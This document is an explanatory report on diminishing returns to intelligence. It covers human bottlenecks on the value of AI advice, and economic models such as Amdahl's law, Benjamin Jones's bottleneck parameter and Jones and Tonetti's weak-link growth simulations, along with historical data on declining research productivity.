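# Diminishing returns to effort and intelligence, and human limits on the value of AI advice

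## What it means to double effort or intelligence, and where people limit advice

The marginal return to an input is the extra result from adding one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. Economists first developed the idea for farm labour. Since 2024, some economists and AI developers have applied it to intelligence, asking how much more will get done if AI systems come to reason better than any human expert. The answer depends partly on whether better thinking can help solve the problems, and partly on the people who have to use the AI's output.

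Suppose the manager of a tile factory asks an AI system how to raise output, and it gives her the best plan any adviser could find, which would raise output by 40 per cent if everyone followed it exactly. If a good human consultant's plan would have raised output by 30 per cent, the best possible adviser adds only 10 percentage points more. How much a better adviser can add is a question about returns to intelligence, and it would arise even in a factory with no people in it.

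The manager may not believe the plan, head office may refuse the money, or the night shift may carry on as before. Suppose output rises by only 5 per cent. Pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage of work that reaches the final result, is then one eighth. The shortfall comes from a human bottleneck, because people have to ask for advice, judge it, agree to it and carry it out, and most of the plan's value is lost during those steps. An outsider who saw only the 5 per cent could not tell whether the plan was poor or the factory had ignored most of a good one.

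### Diminishing returns, negative returns and ceilings

Suppose the factory has one kiln and the manager adds workers to it one at a time. The figures are invented.

| Workers | Tiles per hour | Added by the last worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 180 | 80 |
| 3 | 240 | 60 |
| 4 | 280 | 40 |
| 5 | 300 | 20 |
| 6 | 300 | 0 |
| 7 | 290 | −10 |

Up to the fifth worker, returns diminish, meaning that each worker adds less than the one before but the total still rises. The kiln is full at 300 tiles, so output has reached a ceiling and the sixth worker adds nothing. The seventh gets in the others' way and reduces the total, so the return is negative. Five workers still make three times as many tiles as one, although people often take "diminishing returns" to mean that more of something is useless.

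A result can keep growing without limit even when returns to effort diminish. If it grows with the square root of effort, each extra hour adds less than the last, but a hundred times the effort still gives ten times the result. Economists express such relations as an elasticity, the percentage change in a result for a one per cent change in an input. A square-root relation has an elasticity of 0.5, so doubling the input multiplies the result by about 1.4. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the input doubles the result.

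All of this assumes a single kiln. A second kiln with its own five workers would make another 300 tiles. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate about AI and economic growth, the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu start from the principle that doubling every input should at least double output, because one could build a copy of whatever already exists. Diminishing returns set in when one input grows and the rest do not. We should expect this if thinking becomes abundant while laboratories, machines and managers stay as they are.

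The AI researcher François Chollet has conjectured that raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, in that at some point there is little left to improve. Noah Smith, who quotes him on the blog Noahpinion (2026), thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds but still expects large gains from AI, partly because anyone with enough chips can run more copies of it. The two views are compatible, since running more copies doesn't require making each one more intelligent.

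### Four ways to add thinking

An employer who wants more thought on a problem can hire more workers, hire workers who think faster, give the same workers more time, or hire more capable ones. These four changes may not bring equal returns. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, imagines all four together in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The "powerful AI" he describes would run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, work on a task for weeks, and surpass Nobel laureates in most fields.

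More workers help to the extent that the work can be divided among them without duplication. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about AI companies, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland assume that the elasticity of useful work with respect to headcount is 0.7 as a company grows from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 as it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. On those assumptions, the first expansion multiplies headcount by five and useful work by about 3.1, while the second multiplies headcount by fifty and useful work by about 3.2. They chose these elasticities to be cautious and did not measure them, but the arithmetic gives a fair idea of how quickly the gains from adding workers can shrink.

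Thinking faster helps when each step needs the result of the one before. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes a scenario that interviewers put to five AI researchers in March 2024, in which every person in their company has 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. That makes 900 times as many hours of thought. Nine hundred copies per person at human speed would provide the same hours, but they would finish a long chain of dependent steps no sooner than one person could.

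Working faster differs from working longer when part of the work takes time outside the worker's head. Greenblatt and Lifland warn of this difference when they compare an ordinary company that has one year with an automated one that has fifty. A company with fifty actual years could spend five of them training a single large model. A company whose staff think fifty times as fast for one year could not, because its chips run no faster. To do the same training, it would have to use fifty times as many chips and finish in about five weeks.

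The effect of better workers is the hardest to quantify. Greenblatt and Lifland believe that a company's best researchers matter more than its median ones, and they assume their automated company has only world-class staff. They guess that with the extra time and people as well, it would improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast as the ordinary company. The guess covers all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much quality alone contributes.

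### Why "twice as intelligent" has no meaning

IQ cannot be used to study what happens when quality doubles, because the scale has no true zero. Inches and grams have one, so twice the number means twice the amount. An IQ score shows where a person stands among others of the same age. A score of 100 is the middle of the population, and 130 is in roughly the top 2 per cent. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, points out that a person who scores 130 is not 30 per cent smarter than one who scores 100, and that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136.

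Psychologists disagree about how much information IQ scores carry. Haier describes an interval scale, though one that only estimates rank. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Misuse of IQ Scores* that the scores at best put people in order. The step from 65 to 80 probably represents a different amount of ability than the step from 100 to 115, they argue, because a standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread and is not a unit of anything. Neither kind of scale supports ratios, so the dispute doesn't affect the question of doubling.

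IQ began as a ratio. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* gives William Stern's formula, which divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average eight-year-old had an IQ of 133. The formula fails from adolescence on, when average scores stop rising with age. Haier recounts that the psychologist Arthur Jensen wanted to replace IQ with response times in milliseconds, which, unlike IQ scores, have a true zero. But on that measure, doubling intelligence would mean responding twice as fast, and speed is already on the list.

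Two replacements do work. The first is the number of average workers needed to match one better worker at a given task. If three ordinary engineers find as many faults in a week as one excellent engineer, she is worth three of them at finding faults. This number will differ from task to task, and it may not exist for some problems, because average workers couldn't solve them however many there were.

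The second is performance per unit of cost or time. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) compares how much of a task a dollar spent on machines gets done with how much a dollar spent on human labour does. Suppose an engineer who earns 60 dollars an hour checks three drawings an hour, at 20 dollars each, and an AI system checks them equally well for 50 cents each. The machine's cost advantage is then 40. This doesn't make it forty times as intelligent, and a fall in the price of chips would raise the figure without any gain in ability. But the figure can be used in calculations, unlike an IQ of 4,000.

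### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

Substitutes are inputs that can replace each other, as a gas kiln can replace an electric one. Complements are inputs that have to be used together. Amodei's example is an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots. A complement in short supply becomes a bottleneck, or weak link, which is a task or input that holds back the whole however much the others improve. Clancy compares technological progress to an assembly line where workers can't help each other, so the slowest worker sets the pace.

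He then works through a case in which machines take over half the tasks an invention requires and do them instantly. If the people who did those tasks stop working, inventions arrive no sooner, because the other half of the work takes just as long. If they retrain and join the remaining tasks, each task has twice the staff and the invention takes half the time. So the gain depends on whether displaced workers can substitute for the scarce ones.

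Besiroglu replies that a bottleneck is rarely absolute. He estimates that with three quarters of all tasks automated, it might take ten times as many "digital workers" to match the effect of doubling every human input. He calls that estimate conservative and expects the digital workers to be available. He thinks the bottleneck raises the computing needed by a factor of five, and that the world will pay for it.

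Scarcity and abundance also work unequally. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its wheat, Greenblatt and Lifland observe, while a farm with a hundred times its usual water gains very little. It follows that one cannot judge what much better thinking would add simply by imagining how much worse thinking would take away. (Greenblatt and Lifland know this objection to their own argument and doubt that it counts for much in AI research, where the supply of computing power has already varied enormously.)

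Some bottlenecks are physical, such as the time cells take to divide. Research on AI itself needs computing power for experiments, and training a new system can take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats both as obstacles that would slow an automated laboratory but might be worked around. Other bottlenecks come from people, and these would disappear if everyone concerned immediately understood the advice, agreed with it and did exactly what it required. A drug trial has both kinds, because it must wait for tumours to respond and for an ethics committee to meet.

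### Four points at which people limit advice

People can limit the value of AI advice when asking for it, judging it, agreeing on it or carrying it out. This four-part grouping is the report's own way of sorting the evidence and does not come from the literature.

Advice is limited first by what people ask. If a man asks a pharmacist for stronger headache tablets without mentioning that he has stopped wearing his glasses, he gets a good answer to the wrong question. Borretti, in *Human Bottlenecks*, recalls a tweet to the effect that your laptop contains a 100-million-dollar startup and you need only find the right words to get it out. Sometimes nobody can put the necessary knowledge into words. The German firm Zeiss makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines, and on Noahpinion Smith attributes this to countless small tricks scattered among its employees, who do not always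 notice that they use them, so no manager could type them into a question. Smith thinks AI could learn such tricks from cameras, gloves and sensors on the factory floor, in which case this limit would loosen.

Someone then has to judge the answer. If one heating engineer tells a homeowner that the boiler needs a part and another says it needs replacing, the homeowner can't tell who is right. Superhuman advice, meaning advice better than any the person could get from a human expert, may make this worse, because its best parts are likely to be the hardest for the person to understand. Some advice is still easy to check, such as which key opens a lock.

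When one person cannot act on advice alone, others have to agree to it. The owners of a block of flats may all accept that the roof leaks but still vote down the repair, because those on the ground floor stay dry. Finally, someone has to carry out the advice. A patient with a bad back may believe the physiotherapist and want to recover, but still give up the exercises after nine days.

Losses at these points compound. If each of the four lets through four fifths of the value, about 41 per cent arrives.

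### Delay, discount and cap

A loss of that kind reduces the value of advice but does not cap it. If 41 per cent of the value always gets through, advice that is twice as good still yields twice the result. The value is capped only if the share getting through shrinks as the advice improves, or if people can absorb only so much change however good the advice is.

A delay is different because the loss ends once the advice is adopted. Suppose the tile factory's plan is worth a million dollars a year. If the factory takes three years to adopt it, the owners lose three million dollars and then get the full gain. If the factory only ever adopts half the plan, they lose half a million a year for as long as it runs. But a delay can become a cap on speed if the factory can work on only one plan at a time, because it then adopts one plan every three years even if the AI produces a better one every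 day. A factory that can work on many plans at once stays three years behind the best advice but improves just as fast as the advice does.

The same distinction appears in the debate on growth. Besiroglu argues that difficulty in replacing human labour would delay very fast growth but not block it, and that growth might even jump once the last tasks were automated. Clancy replies that machines took over one task after another in the twentieth century while American growth stayed near 2 per cent a year. In his view, each bottleneck may be temporary, but new ones may keep appearing. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly distinguishes soft constraints on dividing research among many AI systems, which slow an acceleration, from hard ones, which prevent it.

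### Where the question came from

The oldest argument for diminishing returns is about land. Turgot in the 1760s, and Malthus and Ricardo in the 1810s, reasoned that each addition of labour to the same fields must eventually yield less extra grain than the one before. In 1975 Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, extended the argument to mental work when he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

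Both versions concern the number of workers. In 2024, Amodei turned to their quality and proposed that people should talk about "marginal returns to intelligence" and look for the factors that become limiting when intelligence is very high. He rejected both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. The nearest work in economics he knew of dealt with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and the intangible investments that firms must make before they benefit from them. A year later, Jones opened his paper with Amodei's passage and built a model for calculating the return.

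## Formal models of how bottlenecks cap the return to intelligence

Amdahl's law, which carries the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes m times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/m)

times as fast. Suppose a research project lasts 100 days, of which the team spends 30 thinking and 70 running tests. If they think twice as fast, they finish in 85 days, which is 1.18 times as fast. If they think ten times as fast, they finish in 73 days. Even if thinking takes no time at all, the tests still take 70 days, so the project can never go more than 1.43 times as fast. Doubling the speed of thought saves 15 days, and all further improvements together save only another 15.

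The cap of 1.43 assumes that the team still runs every test. A team that thinks better, not just faster, might realise that half the tests are unnecessary. The testing would then take 35 days, and with instant thinking the project would go nearly three times as fast.

The calculation also assumes that nobody moves to other work. Suppose thinking takes 30 per cent of both the budget and the time. If the team spends that money on testing instead, and testing speeds up in proportion to its budget, the 70 days of testing fall to 49 and the project goes 2.04 times as fast. Clancy makes this point about displaced workers who retrain.

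### Better machines in a laboratory

Benjamin Jones allows for this movement of money in his 2025 model of AI in research. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among tasks, some of which machines can do, to make progress as fast as possible. Progress depends on an average of the laboratory's output on each task, and the bottleneck parameter θ determines the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. For example, a driver who covers half the distance at 30 miles an hour and half at 60 averages only 40, because she spends longer on the slow half. Amdahl's law averages speeds in the same way, so it corresponds to θ = −1. As θ falls further, the average moves towards the lowest single value.

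Let s be the share of the laboratory's spending that goes on machines, and suppose machines become m times as good at the tasks they already do. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s(1 − m^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

With θ = −1, b is one half. We can treat everything that holds progress back as adding up to 1, with machine tasks contributing s and human tasks 1 − s. If machines become 100 times as good, their part shrinks to a tenth of its size, because the square root of 100 is 10, while the human part stays the same. If s is one third, the total falls to 0.7, and progress increases by a factor of 1/0.7², or about 2.04.

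Jones uses one third because labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in statistics for the United States and other rich countries. The table applies his formula to four values of θ. His main examples use θ = −1, and the last column is the limiting case in which the cap disappears.

| Machines become better by | θ = −4 | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 | θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
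| 10 times | 1.51 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.15 |
| 100 times | 1.63 | 2.04 | 2.48 | 4.64 |
| Infinitely | 1.66 | 2.25 | 3.38 | no cap |

If machines become twice as good, progress speeds up by between 21 and 26 per cent, whichever column is right. For small improvements, the elasticity of progress with respect to machine quality equals s, the spending share, and does not depend on θ. A laboratory's accounts are therefore enough to estimate roughly what a doubling would add. But θ matters a great deal for improvements of a hundredfold or more, which people tend to have in mind when they talk about superhuman AI.

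The figures in the table are multiples of the rate of progress, so progress continues even at the lowest cap. A laboratory that progresses 2.25 times as fast makes 22.5 years' worth of progress in a decade, if the problems stay equally hard. The model allows for problems getting harder as a field advances, which would make later gains smaller than the initial ones.

The cap of 2.25 is also the product of two equal gains of 1.5. Perfect machines remove the third of the delay that machine tasks cause, which makes everything 1.5 times as fast. They also free a third of the budget, so the laboratory can spend 1.5 times as much on its human tasks. For the second gain, the laboratory must be able to hire 50 per cent more researchers at the same wage. Jones assumes fixed wages partly because research is only about 3 per cent of the economy. That assumption seems reasonable for one laboratory, but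 if every laboratory in a field tried to hire at once, there might not be enough trained people, and the cap would be closer to 1.5.

Besides computers, a laboratory pays for microscopes, centrifuges, buildings and materials, which a more intelligent AI does not change. If AI does half of the machine tasks, infinitely good AI would speed up progress by just 1.44 times.

### Giving machines more of the tasks

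The caps so far assume that machines improve only at tasks they already do. The caps rise quickly once machines also take over tasks from people. With the same one third and θ = −1, and machines infinitely good at everything they do, the caps are as follows.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| A quarter | 4 |
| Half | 9 |
| Three quarters | 36 |
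| 90 per cent | 225 |

Progress speeds up much less if machines take over more tasks without getting better at them. In a case Jones works through, machines start out doing half of all research tasks and take over the rest at their present level of quality, and progress speeds up by only 2.25 times. Very large speedups require machines that are both widely useful and very good at the tasks they do.

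He uses this to test Amodei's picture of millions of AI geniuses in a data centre. He calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With θ = −1, AI cannot be transformative, however good it is, until it has taken over about half of what human researchers do. At 60 per cent, the machines have to become roughly 100 times as good, and at 80 per cent about ten times. On these numbers, a laboratory director would often do better to find more tasks for an AI of moderate ability than to wait for a better one.

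The same table can represent a human bottleneck. Suppose AI takes over everything except asking for advice, judging it, agreeing to it and carrying it out, and these steps make up a tenth of what researchers do now. The table then gives a cap of 225, which is 15 times 15. One factor of 15 comes from spending the whole budget on the remaining steps. Money can speed up some of them, since a laboratory can hire more technicians, but an ethics committee with 15 times the budget wouldn't decide 15 times as fast. If money makes no difference to the human steps, the cap falls to 15.

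In addition to bottlenecks within a field, Jones expects a second round when fields combine, because an economy, like a laboratory, depends heavily on whatever improves slowest. Similarly, someone who survives cancer can still die of heart disease, so much longer lives would require progress against many diseases at once.

### Where the estimates of θ come from

The main evidence for θ = −1 is a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They assumed that research results depend on the kind of average of inputs described above, and estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields from how results varied with inputs. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

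The inputs that varied in that study were people. Jones acknowledges this and thinks the same analytic principles apply to machines. One reason for doubt is that an AI could differ from researchers far more than they differ from each other. Take two inputs that count equally and both start at 1. If one doubles, the harmonic mean (θ = −1) rises to 1.33 and the geometric mean (θ = 0) to 1.41, which would be hard to tell apart in untidy data about researchers. If one rises to 1,000, the harmonic mean is 2 and the geometric mean is 32. Differences among researchers may well resemble the doubling more than the thousandfold rise, so a curve that fits them closely could still give badly wrong predictions for an AI far beyond any of them.

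The estimate of θ may also mean something different once laboratories use AI. In a team of two scientists, θ describes how much the weaker one holds back the stronger while both stay on the team. With AI, the laboratory might give the weaker scientist's work to another copy of the system, or reorganise the project so that nobody has to do it. We can't learn from a study of people how often this would be possible.

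Jones also argues from experience with earlier machines that θ must be low. His computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, brought a similar speedup to one part of drug design without greatly speeding up the rest.

Another possible explanation, besides a low θ, is that the improved task is only a small part of the work. If matrix inversion accounted for 1 per cent of the cost of economic research, making it a million times faster would speed up research by only 15 per cent even at θ = 0, where no cap exists. These cases are therefore good evidence that being extremely good at a narrow task has limited effects, but much weaker evidence about a system that is good at most tasks.

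His other argument is that if a mistake in one essential step ruins the whole project, as a weak beam ruins a building, then θ must be zero or lower. The economist Michael Kremer built his 1993 O-ring theory of development on this idea, naming it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The argument implies that some tasks are indispensable, but θ could still be zero or any negative number. In the table of machine improvements, that range includes both a cap of 1.66 and no cap at all.

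### Intelligence and physical work

Benjamin Jones divides research by who or what performs each task, while Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the whole economy by whether a task needs a body. One is an AI expert and the other an economist, and they wanted to learn which assumptions lead the two professions to such different forecasts.

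In Kording and Marinescu's model, an intelligence sector produces everything that people could do remotely, and a physical sector produces everything that requires someone or something to be there. Each sector has its own equipment and workers, but workers can move between them. The two sectors' outputs are then combined, as a meal combines a recipe with a cook's work. Kording and Marinescu know of no recipe that dramatically increases people's enjoyment of food. Similarly, better teaching materials help a school, but somebody still has to use them in the classroom.

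The physical sector also includes mostly mental work that requires a person to be present, such as surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court. So part of the model's physical limit comes from people's rules and preferences. If a court accepted written arguments in place of a hearing, arguing the case would move to the intelligence sector without any advance in robotics.

AI becomes cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so in Kording and Marinescu's model machines take over intelligence tasks first and workers move into physical ones. If intelligence and physical output are complements, each addition of AI raises total output by less than the last, and total output approaches a ceiling as long as physical production stays the same. They call this intelligence saturation. In one simulation, where the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise while AI takes over the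 intelligence sector and level off some time after it has replaced the last worker there.

If the two kinds of output are substitutes, more AI can keep raising production even after physical production has stopped growing. The model allows for either case, but its main results assume the outputs are complements, based on an estimate of how easily capital replaces labour in manufacturing. That estimate doesn't measure how easily thinking replaces physical work, which is what the model needs. The paper acknowledges that technology might turn physical tasks into virtual ones over time, which would make the outputs easier to substitute and raise the ceiling.

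### Infinite software

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones) and Tonetti (2026) apply the idea of weak links to American economic history and then to the future. In their model, either a person or a machine can do a given task, but production needs every task. They describe the bottleneck by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can make up for another. Since σ = 1/(1 − θ), Benjamin Jones's θ of −1 equals a σ of 0.5. Charles Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their March 2026 draft, which corresponds to a θ of about −2.3 and a stronger bottleneck.

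Suppose software became infinitely productive tomorrow. If some set of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy and machines become infinitely good at it, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. Infinite productivity in software would raise output by about 2 per cent with σ at 0.5 and by just under 1 per cent with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation for all the work that people could do at a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 18 per cent with σ at 0.3, by 50 per cent at 0.5 and by 238 per cent at 0.75.

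Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another version, from an essay by Charles Jones in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. (The blogger is the journal's managing editor.) In Jones's essay, output would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced half of all inputs by taking over cognitive labour. That matches a σ of 0.2. The same formula gives 35 per cent with the March value of 0.3, so a small change in σ nearly doubles the gain.

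These gains look tiny partly because the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. It assumes the programmers don't move to other work, whereas in Benjamin Jones's laboratory they would. With a third of the work infinitely productive and σ at 0.5, his formula gives 2.25 and this one gives 1.5. The calculation for software also covers only what software does today. People who expect a great deal from AI usually expect free software to take over tasks that people now do by hand, which could make the gain much larger.

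The evidence that σ is below 1 is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. Jones and Tonetti point out that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

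Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of these studies supports a value of 0.3, and two other recent papers report 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Firms in those studies could hand more tasks to machines when wages rose, so Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much of past growth came from using machines for more tasks. They imagine that from 1950 onwards machines kept improving at their actual rate, but nobody could use them for anything machines weren't already doing. Tractors would keep getting better, but people would still do the work of typists.

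They estimate that American private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and equipment produces, between 1950 and 2023. Actual growth was 1.2 per cent a year, and about 1 percentage point of that would have been lost. The machines would have become extremely good at their old tasks, but output would have depended more and more on the tasks that people still did. This agrees with Benjamin Jones's result for laboratories, where taking over more tasks was worth far more than improving at the old ones.

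In the model, switching from a person to a machine adds nothing by itself, because a firm switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. In private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. An executive who judged an AI system by its first year might therefore find no benefit even if adopting it was right.

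The 87 per cent figure depends on which tasks machines did in each decade. Jones and Tonetti had a ChatGPT research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. They call this measurement "heroic". By the tool's estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the draft gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57 per cent.

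The estimates have also changed between drafts. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap at 5 points or more, but by March the minimum across industries was 3. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises a February talk by the two economists and attributes around half of past growth to automation, though this may not measure quite the same thing as the 87 per cent. Automation accounts for a large part of growth on either figure, but more precise claims deserve little weight.

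### Simulated growth paths

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, so that machines help produce the ideas that improve machines. In one scenario, automation continues much as it has since 1950, and in the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

If the historical pattern continues, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been with constant growth. It makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually do everything or will always leave 3 per cent of tasks to people. In the fast scenario, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. (No real economy has infinite income,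 so this marks the date by which the equations have stopped describing one.)

The numbers in the March draft were provisional, and they later changed. Charles Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give 4.7, 7.3 and 13 per cent for the fast scenario and almost the same figures as the draft for the slow one. His February slides had only one scenario, in which any explosion lay far in the future. Before the March draft appeared, Coey (2026) replied to an early version of the paper in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the version he quotes, output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. He attributes the disagreement between economists and AI developers largely to the economists' belief in weak links.

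Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) largely accepts the model but disputes its inputs. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fast scenario, because he thinks robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. He argues that once people are no longer the weak link, σ no longer matters for the bottleneck they caused. He also complains that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect systems that can learn many tasks at once, whereas older machines learned one.

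This is a fair criticism of a forecast that extends past trends, but it replaces those trends with a prediction about robots. That prediction rests mainly on rapid progress in cognitive tasks, and he only asserts that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Even he expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030.

### Growth that explodes despite bottlenecks

Several economists have argued that growth could explode despite bottlenecks if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti cite Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among them. Even if bottlenecks cap what better machines can add today, faster research also produces new machines, which take over more tasks and speed up research again. Growth can therefore accelerate even when the gain from each round is modest.

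Whether growth explodes depends on how much of each gain feeds back into the next. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with a single number. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if the number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. The number is 0.95 in their historical scenario and 2.06 in their fast one. At 0.95, growth approaches 19 per cent a year, though this takes a very long time. At 0.90, the same formula would give 9 per cent.

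By their approximate formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 while leaving the historical pace of automation unchanged increases the number from about 1 to 1.3. A σ of 0.5 is the same as a θ of −1, the value Benjamin Jones uses to show how tightly bottlenecks limit the effect of better machines. So a bottleneck that keeps perfect machines from more than roughly doubling the speed of research may still be too weak to prevent an eventual explosion.

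Charles Jones accepts that growth could explode but expects this to happen slowly. He observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Conversable Economist adds organisational and political change as possible weak links, so progress could also depend on the people who must agree to a plan, as well as those who carry it out.

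### What a cap requires

In these models, better thinking hits a permanent ceiling only if tasks are complements, at least one indispensable task is one AI can never perform, and people cannot keep adding resources to that task. If tasks are not complements (θ ≥ 0), there is no ceiling, however small the share of tasks that AI performs.

The list of tasks must stay fixed too. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks, such as tilling soil, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This covers much redesign, but it doesn't allow a task to be dropped altogether, as when a photographer buys a digital camera and no longer needs to develop film. New tools can also create work for people, such as checking what an AI has done. Benjamin Jones mentions particle physics, where computers transformed some central tasks and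 people still perform a large share of the research. The list can therefore grow or shrink, and the equations don't show which.

The dispute over a cap is almost entirely about whether thinking can substitute for other inputs, and in AI research the answer can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Whitfill and Wu estimated how well thinking substitutes for computing power at leading AI companies and got conflicting results. In their basic version the two were substitutes, so a great many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced models, which makes experiments at the frontier more expensive, the two became complements, so a shortage of chips would limit what more researchers could achieve.

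Benjamin Jones proposes measuring θ by experiment. PaperBench, which tests AI systems on replicating 20 machine-learning papers, divides the work into 8,316 tasks that examiners can grade separately. The best system Jones cites could do 21 per cent of the work. Researchers could deliberately improve or worsen the work on some tasks and measure how the whole replication changes. This would replace the value of θ from human teams with one from AI, but it would still describe replication with a list of tasks drawn up in advance, and a laboratory with much better advice might choose a different list.

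## Long-run records of research effort and progress

Besides modelling bottlenecks, we can estimate what better machines would add to research by looking at how much progress followed in fields where research effort grew many times over. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Charles Jones (whose model of weak links appears above) and colleagues, compares research effort with progress in computer chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. They found that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

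### Measuring effort and progress

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually measures progress as a growth rate, such as the 35 per cent a year by which transistor counts rose. It measures effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. A company that spends 10 million dollars on research when such workers earn 100,000 dollars has 100 effective researchers. Someone who earns twice the usual wage counts as two, so the measure partly accounts for ability. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. Many theories of growth assume that it stays constant, in which case a fixed number of researchers could keep incomes growing by 2 per cent a year for ever.

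An earlier working paper with the same title, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives the figures field by field. American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. For chips, it halved about every 10 years. Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research effort on these crops grew between threefold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and what counts as research.

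The medical results vary more. Bloom and colleagues compare the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of publications or clinical trials on each disease. For cancer as a whole, research productivity halves every 12 years if effort is measured by trials and every 116 years if it is measured by publications. In some cancer research, productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. They also study companies listed on American stock exchanges, using sales growth as one measure of new ideas. Research productivity fell by about 9 per cent a year on average, although it rose in 22 per cent of the 1,712 companies whose sales they followed over two decades. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews the study alongside other evidence and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder.

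### The idea production function

Economists summarise such records with an equation for how research produces growth:

growth = a · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as transistors per chip or the productivity of the whole economy, and growth is the yearly percentage rise in A. R is the number of effective researchers, and a is a constant that sets the units. The duplication exponent λ describes how fully research done at the same time adds up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth, and if it is 0.5, doubling them multiplies growth by 1.41. The last term represents ideas getting harder to find. When β is 0, past progress doesn't affect how much research the next 1 per cent of growth takes. When β is 1, that amount doubles each time technology doubles, and when β is 3, it rises eightfold.

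With λ at 1, if a country doubles its researchers and keeps twice as many as it would otherwise have had, growth doubles at once. But technology then advances faster, so further progress gets harder sooner and growth gradually falls back to its old rate. By then, A^β is twice what it would have been, so A is 2^(1/β) times what it would have been, and it stays ahead by that proportion.

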